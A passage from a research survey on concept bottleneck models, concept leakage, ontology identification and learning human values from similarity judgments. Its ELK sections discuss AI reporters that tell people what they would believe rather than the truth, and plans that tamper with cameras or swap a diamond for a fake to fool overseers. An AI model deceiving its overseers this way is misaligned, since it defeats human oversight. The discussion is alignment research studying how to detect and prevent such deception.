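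Training in stages can leak too, even though *g* never receives the answers. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They used handwritten digits with the fours and fives removed, and gave the model two units, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The task was to say whether a digit is odd or even. The true value of both concepts was always "no", so they were useless for the task and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

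This happens because a unit's confidence depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 may get a slightly higher value than a 0 because it looks more like a 4. The two units therefore encode roughly where each image lies among all the images, and *f* can use that position to predict whether the digit is odd or even. The same effect occurred with units trained on arbitrary "concepts" with no meaning.

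Leakage gets worse when a concept is missing from the list. In an artificial task, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts held, but the model had units for only two of the facts. Mahinpei and colleagues measured how often a random "yes" case scored above a random "no" case. A network given the true values of the two facts reached 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two units must also have carried information about the third fact.

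### Remedies and what they cost

It helps to know how much leakage there is before trying to remove it. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the unit values ĉ give about the answer *y* once the true concepts *c* are known:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

*H* is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If the two black-winged species are equally common, knowing that the wings are black leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species. Knowing whether the unit output 0.9 or 0.8 removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit. Measuring leakage doesn't reduce the model's accuracy or readability, but it doesn't remove any leakage. With many units and continuous values, researchers can only estimate it.

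The simplest way to remove the gap is to round the values. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes models with hard concepts, where *f* learns from true labels and accepts only 0 or 1. Both black-winged birds now get a 1, so the model can no longer distinguish them. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that, on data whose concepts were deliberately uninformative, accuracy was high with unrounded values and fell, as expected, to about 0.5 with hard ones. The lost accuracy was spurious in that test, but in a real task with an incomplete list of concepts, users lose correct answers.

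Hard concepts can also leak information. A set of yes-or-no values can narrow down which image the model received, even if no single concept is relevant to the task. Mahinpei and colleagues found this leakage with a modest number of meaningless hard concepts, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) raises the same problem.

Havasi and colleagues traced part of the accuracy loss to models predicting each concept separately, which can lead a model to rate both "fur" and "scales" as fairly likely in the same animal. They instead predicted the concepts one after another, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones. This keeps the labels readable but takes longer, which led later researchers to look for faster methods, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025).

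For information missing from the list, they added unnamed units, known as a side channel. This recovers accuracy at the expense of readability, since part of the answer now comes from units that nobody has labelled. To show how large that part might be, the team defined a completeness score:

$$C = \frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

*C* is the information the named concepts give about the answer, divided by the information the concepts and the input give together. For example, if four equally common species are easy to tell apart in photographs, and two have black wings and two have white, identifying the species takes two bits and wing colour supplies one, so *C* is 0.5. Users can also have the model answer without the side channel, by averaging over the values the channel's units usually take for the given concepts.

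Researchers disagree about whether side channels interfere with corrections. Havasi and colleagues report that theirs did not, while *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* says that side channels sacrifice both interpretability and the ability to intervene. Koh and colleagues had already noted the difficulty. If someone corrects "black wings" but the side channel also carries wing colour, the old value still influences the answer. Adding an unnamed unit also doesn't ensure that it will learn the missing information. When Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare unit for the third fact in their artificial task, the unit didn't reliably learn it, and the named units remained mixed.

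Another option is to change what training rewards. An ordinary bottleneck only requires that the concept be predictable from the unit. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also requires that the unit's value be predictable from the concept. Suppose the "black wings" unit outputs 0.9 for one black-winged species and 0.8 for another, and the two are equally common. The best prediction from "black wings" alone is 0.85, which is wrong for both, so training pushes the two values together. As with rounding, the species become indistinguishable if nothing else on the list separates them.

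Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Complete lists of concepts are rare, and a model with no concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles unless it gets that information some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes training models to answer accurately even after someone replaces every concept with its true value. The leaked information is benign if the model remains accurate and correcting its concepts still works.

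This would fix the wrong label that appeared when the reader corrected both birds to 1.0, but it wouldn't tell the reader why the model separates them. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. That seems too strong, because if a model has hard concepts and no side channel, a reader who knows *f* can work out every answer from the displayed values, including the wrong ones. The choice between the two kinds of model depends on whether the user mainly needs correct answers or a full explanation of the model's answers.

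### Language models with named concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) applied the design to text. To classify texts, they had ChatGPT list concepts typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews. A separate model scored how close each text was in meaning to each concept, and these scores replaced human labels. On four datasets, the finished models were between 94.1% and 99.3% accurate, within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary model fine-tuned for the same task and slightly better on two of the datasets.

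Some of this accuracy comes from putting the answer into the concept labels. Before training, the team set a text's score for a concept to zero whenever ChatGPT had listed that concept under a class other than the text's own. A glowing review that mentions high prices therefore counts as not containing "overpriced", and the unit learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". This step raised accuracy by 1.0 to 4.9 points. The team says it corrects bad scores, and it may partly do so, but it also trains the units to leak the answer. Human raters scored the match between units and labels at 4.12 out of 5, but they judged only the texts that activated each unit most, so they could not notice favourable reviews that the "overpriced" unit had missed.

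The team also removed "overpriced" from the model, which changed its classification of 2,726 reviews from negative to positive. According to another language model, 79% of these reviews complained about the price. It did not clearly find the concept in the other 564. Some of these may be its mistakes, but leakage would produce the same result.

To generate text, a model needs far more information than a few concepts can hold. Sun and colleagues therefore added unnamed units to Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, alongside named units for the classes in each dataset. To keep the unnamed units from carrying the concept information themselves, they used adversarial training. They trained a small classifier to recover the concept from the unnamed units, while training those units to make the classifier fail. They then tested steering by setting one named unit very high and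 checking whether the generated text belonged to that unit's class.

| Measure | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept detected, without adversarial step | 96.8% | 98.3% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| Concept detected, with adversarial step | 96.4% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Steering worked, without adversarial step | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Steering worked, with adversarial step | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
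| Random choice of class | 50% | 50% | 25% | 7% |

Without the adversarial step, the model's units detected the right concept on DBpedia 99.3% of the time, but setting them changed the output as intended in only 21% of cases. The units were labeled accurately, but the model generated its text mostly from something other than these units.

The design somewhat reduced fluency, which the team measured by how poorly another language model predicted the generated text. Lower scores are better. On Yelp, the concept model scored 13.0 and an ordinary fine-tuned model scored 6.6, though the concept model did slightly better on DBpedia. The team considers these differences minor because incoherent text can score around 500.

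### Supervising concepts from the start of training

Sun's team added concepts to existing models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model trained with concepts from the beginning at the company Guide Labs. The team extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into just over 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator to label more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens.

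Just before the output, the model breaks its internal vector into three parts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes them as the 33,000 supervised concepts, about 100,000 more that the model discovers during training, and a residual for whatever is left. The score for a possible next token *t* is then a sum:

$$\ell_t = \sum_i a_i\,(k_i \cdot w_t) + \sum_j b_j\,(u_j \cdot w_t) + r \cdot w_t$$

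Here *k*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ are the directions for supervised and discovered concepts, *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are their activations, *r* is the residual, and *w*_t is the output vector for the token. If "sport" contributes 2.0 to the score for "ball", setting its activation to zero lowers the score by exactly 2.0.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models differ from it in many other ways, so the fairer comparison is between the series of smaller models the team trained with and without concepts. Adding concepts made these models slightly worse, but the loss did not grow with scale. The larger models also predicted concepts better and relied less on the residual. All of these results come from the model's developer.

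Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) gives an example of correction. A prompt leads the model to write instructions for explosive devices, and the company traces the output to particular concepts and suppresses them while the model runs. The example demonstrates the method but doesn't show how often it works or what else the suppression changes.

In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs claims that the design forces every prediction through concepts people can interpret. Guide Labs' description of the model is less absolute, since both the residual and the discovered concepts contribute to the output. People have to name the discovered concepts afterwards, for instance from the words they promote most strongly. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which builds a smaller text model of this kind, warns that automatically generated names can sound plausible on weak evidence,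 so it checks separately whether the evidence supports a name and whether changing the named unit affects the prediction.

A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that rewarding a model for matching concept labels could make it look interpretable even if those concepts have no effect on its decisions. The sum above partly answers this, because every active concept contributes a known amount to the scores. But it doesn't show that the "sport" direction carries only information about sport. The layers that set its activity are an ordinary network and could pass extra information through it, as the bird model did with 0.9 and 0.8. Even without leakage, a correct label wouldn't show how those layers arrived at the concept.

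A label that someone has checked on new examples is therefore good evidence that a unit detects the concept. To find out whether the model's answers depend on that concept, researchers have to change the unit's value and see how the output changes. They also have to replace the model's predicted concept values with the true ones. If this makes the model less accurate, it was probably using the units to carry other information.

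## Finding a human concept inside a machine's model of the world

Designers can only assign named units to concepts they thought of in advance and could label. A model that predicts the world well will also have many variables that nobody chose. Finding the variables that match a given human concept is called ontology identification, a problem researchers first studied using imaginary machines.

### Diamonds before and after nuclear physics

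*Ontology identification problem*, an Arbital article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a machine with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to make diamonds. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) explains that he chose diamonds because they have a precise physical definition as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. The example therefore avoids the vagueness of human values.

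The designers could still fail, because their physics may be wrong about what carbon ultimately consists of. Even if their physics is right, they may be unable to find diamonds in the machine's model. Suppose a program predicts the images from a webcam. The designers can read its output, because it has the same format as the camera's images. The program might contain an atom-by-atom simulation of the room, but they would have no way to count the diamonds in it. Rewarding the machine for pictures of diamonds wouldn't help, since it could hold such pictures up to its webcam.

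One response is to fix the concept in advance. Programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei might require the machine to describe every possible world as a collection of indivisible atoms, listing each atom's type (carbon is "type 6") and bonds. Diamonds are then easy to find, but the machine can't describe a world with nuclear physics. When experiments reveal nuclei, the simplest explanation it can express is a giant computer, built from indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the machine's camera. The machine then tries to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside that computer. The programmers can still read its concept of a diamond, but the concept no longer refers to real diamonds.

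Common sense suggests redefining carbon as any atom with six protons. Yudkowsky calls this step utility rebinding and says nobody has proposed a formula for it. Even a sensible redefinition leaves choices open, such as whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, still counts. He compares this to asking how much chimpanzees matter once we understand minds as made up of parts. A machine with human concepts couldn't look up the answer, because the human concept doesn't contain one.

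A comment under the article objects that the problem comes from writing the goal into one model by hand. If a machine had learned what a word refers to, it could apply the same learning procedure again after its model of physics changed. This fits today's models, which learn their concepts. But people would still have to check that the machine had learned the intended concept rather than one that only matches it in the examples.

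### Translating between two models

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, shows how a goal might carry over between two very small models of the world. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations.

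De Blanc looks for a map φ that gives, for each location in the new model, a probability for each location in the old one, and for a second map in the other direction. A good pair of maps passes a simple test. If we translate a location into the old model, take a step there and translate back, we should end up where the same step leads in the new model. Both models should also predict the same observations. A program started from random maps and adjusted them to reduce the mismatches. Its best result in ten runs was:

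| New location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old location | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |

The value of a new location *s* is then the average value of the old locations *t* that it might correspond to:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(t)$$

The right end of the longer corridor gets a value of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, as common sense suggests. But if the goal had been to stand at the second location, the same map would give the middle of the new corridor a value of 0.503, even though nobody decided that standing there is about half as good as reaching the goal.

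The method assumes that the two models have almost the same structure, and it becomes impractical for large models. It still suggests a reason to give machines human-like ontologies, since the closer two models are in structure, the closer the map between them can come to pairing variables one to one. But high representational alignment is a weaker condition than the one de Blanc requires, because a similarity matrix doesn't record what happens when someone acts on things.

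### Caring about what nobody observes

People's values mostly concern things they infer, such as another person's happiness. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, calls these latent variables in a person's model of the world. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has a genocide in a country that the pictures hardly show. The person ranks that world as high as a similar one without the genocide, and gives a low rank only to worlds whose pictures include mass graves. The AI may conclude that people object to genocide only when they see evidence of it.

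The person cares about whether the killing happens, whether or not they know about it. An AI that serves this value has to find the matching fact in its own model, but there may not be one. For example, someone might sincerely want ghosts to be happy. Wentworth therefore defines the pointers problem as finding which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to a person's latent variables, and saying what "correspond" means. An AI that adopts the person's model may predict badly, but a better model may not contain the variables that the person's values depend on.

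Giving an AI a human-like ontology is a compromise between these options. The AI keeps a counterpart for each human concept, but its model may be less accurate, and it can also keep concepts that people would give up if they knew more. A commenter on Wentworth's post argues that the right correspondence depends on what people would endorse, since they have experience revising their concepts when something they valued turns out not to exist. If so, copying people's current concepts isn't enough.

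### Translating the machine's model or imitating a person

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, asks how training could solve this problem. Its example is a vault with a diamond inside. A network called the predictor predicts what a camera will show next from earlier footage and a planned sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a search picks the actions whose videos rate best. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect. But to predict that video, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form.

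The team therefore adds a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The team trains the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hopes it will also answer honestly in harder cases.

Two different reporters can pass this training. The *direct translator* uses the predictor's own variables. If the predictor stores what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and checks whether that point is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the footage, the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person would conclude from them. The table compares the two in four simplified cases.

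| Case | Diamond in the vault? | Person's conclusion | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No | No |
| Glare hides it from the camera | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A perfect fake replaces it | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Mistaken labels in the training data favour the simulator. If glare leads the person to mislabel two of 100 cases, the simulator matches all 100 labels and the translator matches 98. Removing those two cases gives both reporters a perfect score, so cleaning the data can at best bring the translator level with the simulator.

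Better-informed labels rule out some bad reporters but not all of them. Suppose there are a hundred software flaws that a person could find in the camera, and a human operator secretly exploits one of them. The operator can label the case correctly even if an observer would miss the trick. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong, but one that simulates a person checking for all hundred flaws gets it right. That reporter would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows. Having AI assistants teach people more physics would help, but Christiano and colleagues point out that training a predictor may uncover facts more efficiently than any process people can follow.

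They reject a training method as soon as they can describe a possible world in which it fails, so their examples don't show that ordinary training would usually produce the simulator. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and consider it plausible that translating is the most natural way to answer. They are also unsure whether ontology identification makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty in getting models to report what they represent.

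### How a human-like ontology could help the translator

If both reporters fit the data, training needs another way to favour the translator. One proposal is to penalise complexity, since the simulator needs a complete description of how people model the world, while the translator only needs a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms.

Suppose the full human model takes 10,000 units to describe and the questions involve 200 concepts (the numbers are invented). The translator is simpler than that model if its definitions average fewer than 50 units. In a model with a variable for each person, "the number of people in the room" has a short definition. In a model that only has physical fields, the definition must first describe atoms in terms of fields, then molecules, then bodies. Christiano and colleagues use this kind of case against the penalty. They argue that as the predictor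 grows, the translations can become longer while the human simulator stays the same size. Keeping the predictor's variables close to human concepts would keep the translations short.

Human-like variables would also leave fewer candidates to search. If a concept matches one variable out of 1,000, finding it takes at least 10 labelled examples, because each yes-or-no label can at best halve the number of candidates. If the concept depends on a combination of three variables, there are about 166 million possible sets of three. Finding the right set takes at least 28 examples, not counting any needed to work out how the three variables combine.

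Both benefits depend on the predictor having a counterpart for the human concept. Christiano and colleagues warn that the most accurate model might contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber". They imagine, for example, an AI that makes long-term forecasts about society from principles that don't involve any individual's beliefs. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the machine's variables are neither simpler nor more detailed versions of ours. Training a model to keep human-like groupings might prevent this. But having a counterpart is not always enough, because the machine whose model contained only indivisible atoms had a perfect one for "diamond" and still lost track of real diamonds.

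### What human judgments cannot teach

Methods such as AligNet also learn from human judgments, so they have the same problem as the reporter's labels. If people are asked to pick the odd one out from a diamond, a glass copy and a lump of coal, those who can't tell the diamond from the copy will pick the coal. A model trained to reproduce their choices will learn to group things that people take to be diamonds, and its representation of the copy will move closer to that of the diamond. AligNet's penalty on large changes may preserve what the model had already learned about the difference, but the human choices don't help to preserve it.

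Collecting more judgments removes individual mistakes, because different people make different ones, but it doesn't remove errors that almost everyone makes. A deception designed to fool people would exploit those shared errors.

Human-like training might also make the human simulator easier to learn. If the model already contains much of what is needed to predict human conclusions, describing the simulator in the example above might take only 500 more units. To be simpler than the simulator, the translator would then need definitions averaging under 2.5 units, compared with 50 before. Whether human-aligned training favours honest reporting therefore depends on which reporter it simplifies more, which an alignment score doesn't measure.

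Labels that don't depend on human judgment can distinguish a reporter that gives the truth from one that gives what people would believe. Someone can open the vault, or test the stone with an instrument, and train the reporter on what they find. A fair test of human-aligned representations would train reporters on ordinary cases, then test them on deceptive ones, where most people are wrong but the experimenters know the truth. It would compare the results with and without the alignment training. This wouldn't cover tampering that nobody can detect even afterwards, the case Christiano and colleagues care about most.

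### Having a concept and aiming at it

Even if the predictor has an accurate concept of the diamond's location, the vault system's search selects plans whose predicted videos people will rate highly, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a perfect fake scores well. To direct the search toward protecting the diamond, the designers would have to make it depend on the diamond's predicted location, for example by rejecting any plan for which an honest reporter answers "no".

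Human-aligned representations don't make this change. They might give the designers a variable that is easier to find and use, but the same variable could also help a system predict how to fool people. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, notes that even a perfect model of people wouldn't solve the problem. An AI that chooses whatever looks good to the modelled person can choose bad options, and someone still has to get the AI to do what people would want.

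A model can represent human values without sharing them, just as a salesman can know exactly what a customer wants without caring whether the customer gets it. A comment in a discussion of Wentworth's views argues that a model that predicts people well probably needs to represent what they value, but that this gives little reason to expect the AI's own goals to resemble those values.

### Would models converge on human concepts anyway?

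Engineering human-like representations may be unnecessary if capable models end up with human concepts on their own. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many different kinds of mind will converge on the same useful summaries of the world. To predict how a gear affects distant parts of a machine, we need its angle of rotation but not the position of every atom. If *X* is the full state of the gear and *Y* is something far away, a good summary *f*(*X*) loses nothing that helps predict *Y*:

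$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X))$$

The summary depends on how the world works, so it should be useful to both people and machines, provided they have experience of the same things. Someone who has never seen snow may have no concept of it, but will quickly form one in a snowy place.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth says this hypothesis is his main disagreement with Yudkowsky. He thinks Yudkowsky expects powerful AIs to think in concepts alien to ours, and he gives that view a 10–20% chance of being right. If Yudkowsky is right, he says, translations of human concepts would be unreliable or impossibly long, and a 99% chance of catastrophe would seem reasonable. If the hypothesis holds, most human concepts have short, faithful translations, and many alignment methods become possible.

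Yudkowsky's reply below the post is less sweeping. He expects some overlap in concepts that only serve to predict nature, such as "electron", less in concepts that concern possible actions, and least in concepts that partly describe the thinker. For example, an AI might have no equivalent of "easy to understand", because it may have no notion of effort. He puts human values in this last group, along with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He separately worries that current training methods can't reliably aim an AI at anything its builders choose, and guesses that this explains more of his disagreement with Wentworth. Wentworth answers that he doesn't expect those methods to aim an AI reliably either. One route he hopes for is "retargeting the search", which means finding the part of a model that searches for plans and then connecting it to a chosen concept. Human-like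 concepts would help only with the second step.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a fellowship essay, argues that advanced systems will probably keep familiar concepts for everyday objects, since there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people use. It argues that alien concepts are likely in fundamental physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own concepts, and in specialised activities, where concepts serve a particular purpose. Other researchers are more doubtful in general. Hewitt and colleagues argue against expecting mach 

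ine concepts to converge with human ones, and Chris Olah has proposed a curve in which interpretability falls again beyond human ability.

Models don't reliably arrive at a human-like layout on their own, even for everyday objects. For example, the classifier placed lizards near plants. Such models may still have human concepts, because a model can place lizards near plants and still recognise every lizard.

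### What models agree on

Broader evidence comes from comparing models with one another. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) summarises it as the claim that models' representations become more similar as the models improve, even if their designs and training data differ. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models are approaching a shared statistical picture of reality.

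This wouldn't by itself show that models approach human concepts. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, states the extra assumption needed, that human brains share the same ideal representation. It then predicts that models should match brain activity better if they are larger, trained on more tasks or able to handle several kinds of input. Researchers can use this prediction to test the link to people, which they can't do by comparing models only with each other.

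The original evidence has also become weaker. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the similarity between models would appear by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that larger models and ways of combining scores across layers can inflate the usual measures. They corrected for this by comparing the real scores with scores from shuffled data, in which the two models' representations of the same item are no longer paired. After the correction, similarity mostly stopped growing with model size on measures of overall similarity, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole similarity matrices.

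Larger models still agreed more on which items were nearest neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours didn't show the same agreement. For example, if one model's three nearest neighbours for a dog are a wolf, a fox and a cat, and another's are a wolf, a fox and a sheep, the models share two of the three neighbours.

For ontology identification, this suggests that a small group such as "dogs and wolves" may have a counterpart in many models even if broad categories such as "living things" don't line up. AligNet mainly changed the layout of broad categories, so it may supply something that scaling alone doesn't. But *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* points out that the measures differ in more than scale, since some compare which items are neighbours and others compare distances. So at every scale, from small groups to broad categories, the models may agree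 on how similarities rank but not on how large they are.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that studies disagreed because they used different criteria for alignment. They experimented on dozens of existing models and thousands of smaller training runs, and concluded that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria independent models reliably meet. If so, nature alone doesn't determine the outcome, and designers have some influence over it.

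Similarity can also come from a model's design, before it has learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Versions with random weights had an average CKA similarity of 0.864, while the trained versions averaged 0.612. The paper concludes that shared architecture explains much of the apparent convergence and that learning makes models more different. The first conclusion is better supported than the second, because Gröger and colleagues found that raw CKA scores can mislead.

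*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes another gap: earlier work mostly studied static pictures and text, and had hardly tested models that predict the results of actions. This matters for the vault because the predictor is such a model.

Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show what a representation means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates the hypothesis to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs for both diamonds and convincing fakes, it might mean "diamond" and sometimes be wrong, or mean "diamond or convincing fake" and always be right. We couldn't determine which by finding the same state in a second model.

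### Concepts that language models are ready to put into words

Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer more direct evidence about human concepts. They looked inside language models at the AI company Anthropic using a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian records how much a small change to each internal value changes each output. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens averages these effects on the model's later output over many contexts to identify concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it mentions them.

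According to the team, these representations resemble the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, a small set of contents that a person can report and deliberately reason about, while most processing remains inaccessible. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the finding as a reportable part of the model's activity in a band of intermediate layers.

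This is encouraging for anyone searching for a human concept, because it suggests that language models keep some concepts in a form that maps onto words and that the models can use flexibly. It is weaker evidence for natural abstractions, because language models learn from text that people wrote and may have inherited human concepts from it rather than found them in the structure of the world. The lens is also built to find what a model could say, so it can't show whether the rest of the model's processing uses human concepts.

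Looking for concepts that are easy to put into words also doesn't separate the translator from the simulator. "The diamond is gone" and "the guard thinks the diamond is safe" both qualify, and a model may represent both. Someone still has to work out which one the model's answer depends on.

### What follows for engineered alignment

If Wentworth is right, powerful models will already have short translations for most human concepts, and extra training on human judgments will add little. It could even do harm by replacing a model's accurate concept of a diamond with our less accurate one. Researchers would do better to find the right variables and aim the system at them. Engineering human-like concepts could still help with today's weaker models.

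If models' concepts are as alien as Wentworth takes Yudkowsky to believe, giving them human-like ones would be very valuable but hard. A model could learn to match human judgments on the cases people label while relying on quite different variables in other cases, as the human simulator does. High agreement on ordinary examples therefore wouldn't show that the model had learned the human concept.

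The evidence better fits a mixed picture, with some convergence on concepts for the physical world and less reason to expect it for concepts that depend on people. If so, engineers should concentrate on concepts like "easy to understand" or "humiliating", which AligNet's photographs of objects hardly cover. Human judgments are also more trustworthy for these concepts. Whether people find an explanation easy to understand is largely a fact about people, so predicting their reaction comes close to getting the concept right. This is only partly true of values, because people's reactions help determine what they value, but someone comparing two worlds from pictures that leave out a genocide can still prefer the wrong one.

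## Learning human values from few judgments in a human-like similarity space

People can't rate every act an AI might take, so an AI that learns values from their judgments has to extend those judgments to unrated acts. If someone says that stealing from a shop is wrong, a sensible learner also becomes warier of leaving a restaurant without paying, but not of buying something in a shop. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) worked out how judging the similarity of acts as people do would help an AI do this, and tested the idea on simulated and real ratings.

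### How a judgment about one act changes the estimate for another

The learner they analysed uses kernel regression, which needs only a similarity matrix and the scores of the acts already tried. It estimates a new act's score by multiplying the act's similarity to each tried act by a weight and adding up the results.

Suppose there are two known acts, with scores *y*₀ and *y*₁. Their similarity to each other is *c*, and the similarity of any act to itself is *v*, which statisticians call the variance. The learner picks the weights *w*₀ and *w*₁ that reproduce the known scores:

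$$v w_0 + c w_1 = y_0, \qquad c w_0 + v w_1 = y_1$$

Adding the two equations gives (*v* + *c*)(*w*₀ + *w*₁) = *y*₀ + *y*₁. If the new act has the same similarity *g* to both known acts, its estimated score is *g*(*w*₀ + *w*₁), so

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{g\,(y_0 + y_1)}{v + c}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that stealing from a shopkeeper scores −2 and refusing to pay a taxi driver scores −1. The new act, which nobody has rated, is leaving a restaurant without paying. With *v* = 1, *c* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.6, the estimate is 0.6 × (−3)/1.2 = −1.5, so the learner predicts that the act is bad.

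If the learner wrongly sets *g* to 0.1, the estimate rises to −0.25 and the act looks almost harmless. An equally large error in *c*, 0.7 instead of 0.2, only moves the estimate to −1.06. The error in *g* matters more because *g* scales the whole estimate, while *c* only affects how far the two known acts count as separate evidence. Wynn and colleagues therefore predict that misjudging how new acts relate to known ones harms learning more than misjudging how the known ones relate to each other.

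This is a tendency with exceptions, even in the small example. Changing *g* alters two cells of the matrix, while changing *c* alters only one. If the learner underestimates only the new act's similarity to the theft, the estimate is −0.56. If it underestimates only the similarity to the milder taxi case, the estimate is −1.19, a smaller error than the one caused by changing *c*.

### Simulated acts with corrupted matrices

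Wynn and colleagues first ran simulations with 50 acts, each defined only by a moral score drawn at random between −3 and 3. They set the similarity of two acts with scores *m*ᵢ and *m*ⱼ to 6 − |*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ|. An act scoring 3 therefore has a similarity of 4 to an act scoring 1, and a similarity of 1 to an act scoring −2.

At each step, the learner chose from ten of the acts. It used Thompson sampling, which means it drew a plausible score for each act from its current estimates and took the act with the highest draw, so it sometimes tried acts it was unsure about. Its reward was the act's true score plus random noise. A run ended once the learner picked the best available act five times in a row.

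The team measured a learner's alignment as the Spearman correlation between its matrix and the true one. To lower alignment, they replaced the scores of up to 50 acts with random ones and recalculated the learner's matrix. The rewards still followed the true scores. The team did this over 2,300 times with three kinds of learner.

| Correlation of alignment with | Kernel regression | Support vector regression | Gaussian process regression |
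|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.711 | 0.750 | 0.647 |
| Number of immoral acts | −0.749 | −0.798 | −0.696 |
| Steps until the run ended | −0.721 | −0.737 | −0.611 |

So the better-aligned learners finished sooner and did less harm along the way. Wynn and colleagues also ran a learner that ignores similarity and judges each act only by its own results. The learners with a similarity matrix did worse than this one when their alignment was below a certain level, which is shown on a graph but not given as a number. This follows from the formula. With a bad matrix, a learner that gets praise for a good act also expects praise for bad ones, and it has to try them to find out otherwise.

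However, the perfect matrix in these simulations nearly gives away the answers. It contains the distance between every pair of moral scores, so anyone who also knew the exact scores of two acts with different scores could calculate the other 48. The similarities people perceive contain much less moral information. For example, stealing a wallet and returning one may seem alike because both involve a wallet. The simulations show that a learner benefits from similarities that track what it is learning, but they don't show that human similarities track morality.

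### Fifty acts rated by people

To test this, the team took 50 acts from the justice category of ETHICS, a dataset of moral scenarios, and reworded them as actions a learner could choose, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Ask the police officer for directions to get home". Twenty people rated how ethical each act was, from 0 to 100. Another 200 rated how similar the acts in each pair were. The similarity question didn't mention morality, so this time the similarity matrix wasn't derived from the ethics scores.

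The team then obtained matrices from 20 language models. For 16 of them, it measured the distances between the vectors the models produced for the descriptions. For the other four, all OpenAI GPT models, it asked each model to rate how related two acts were from 0 to 1. Those four matrices contain the models' answers, which may differ from their internal representations.

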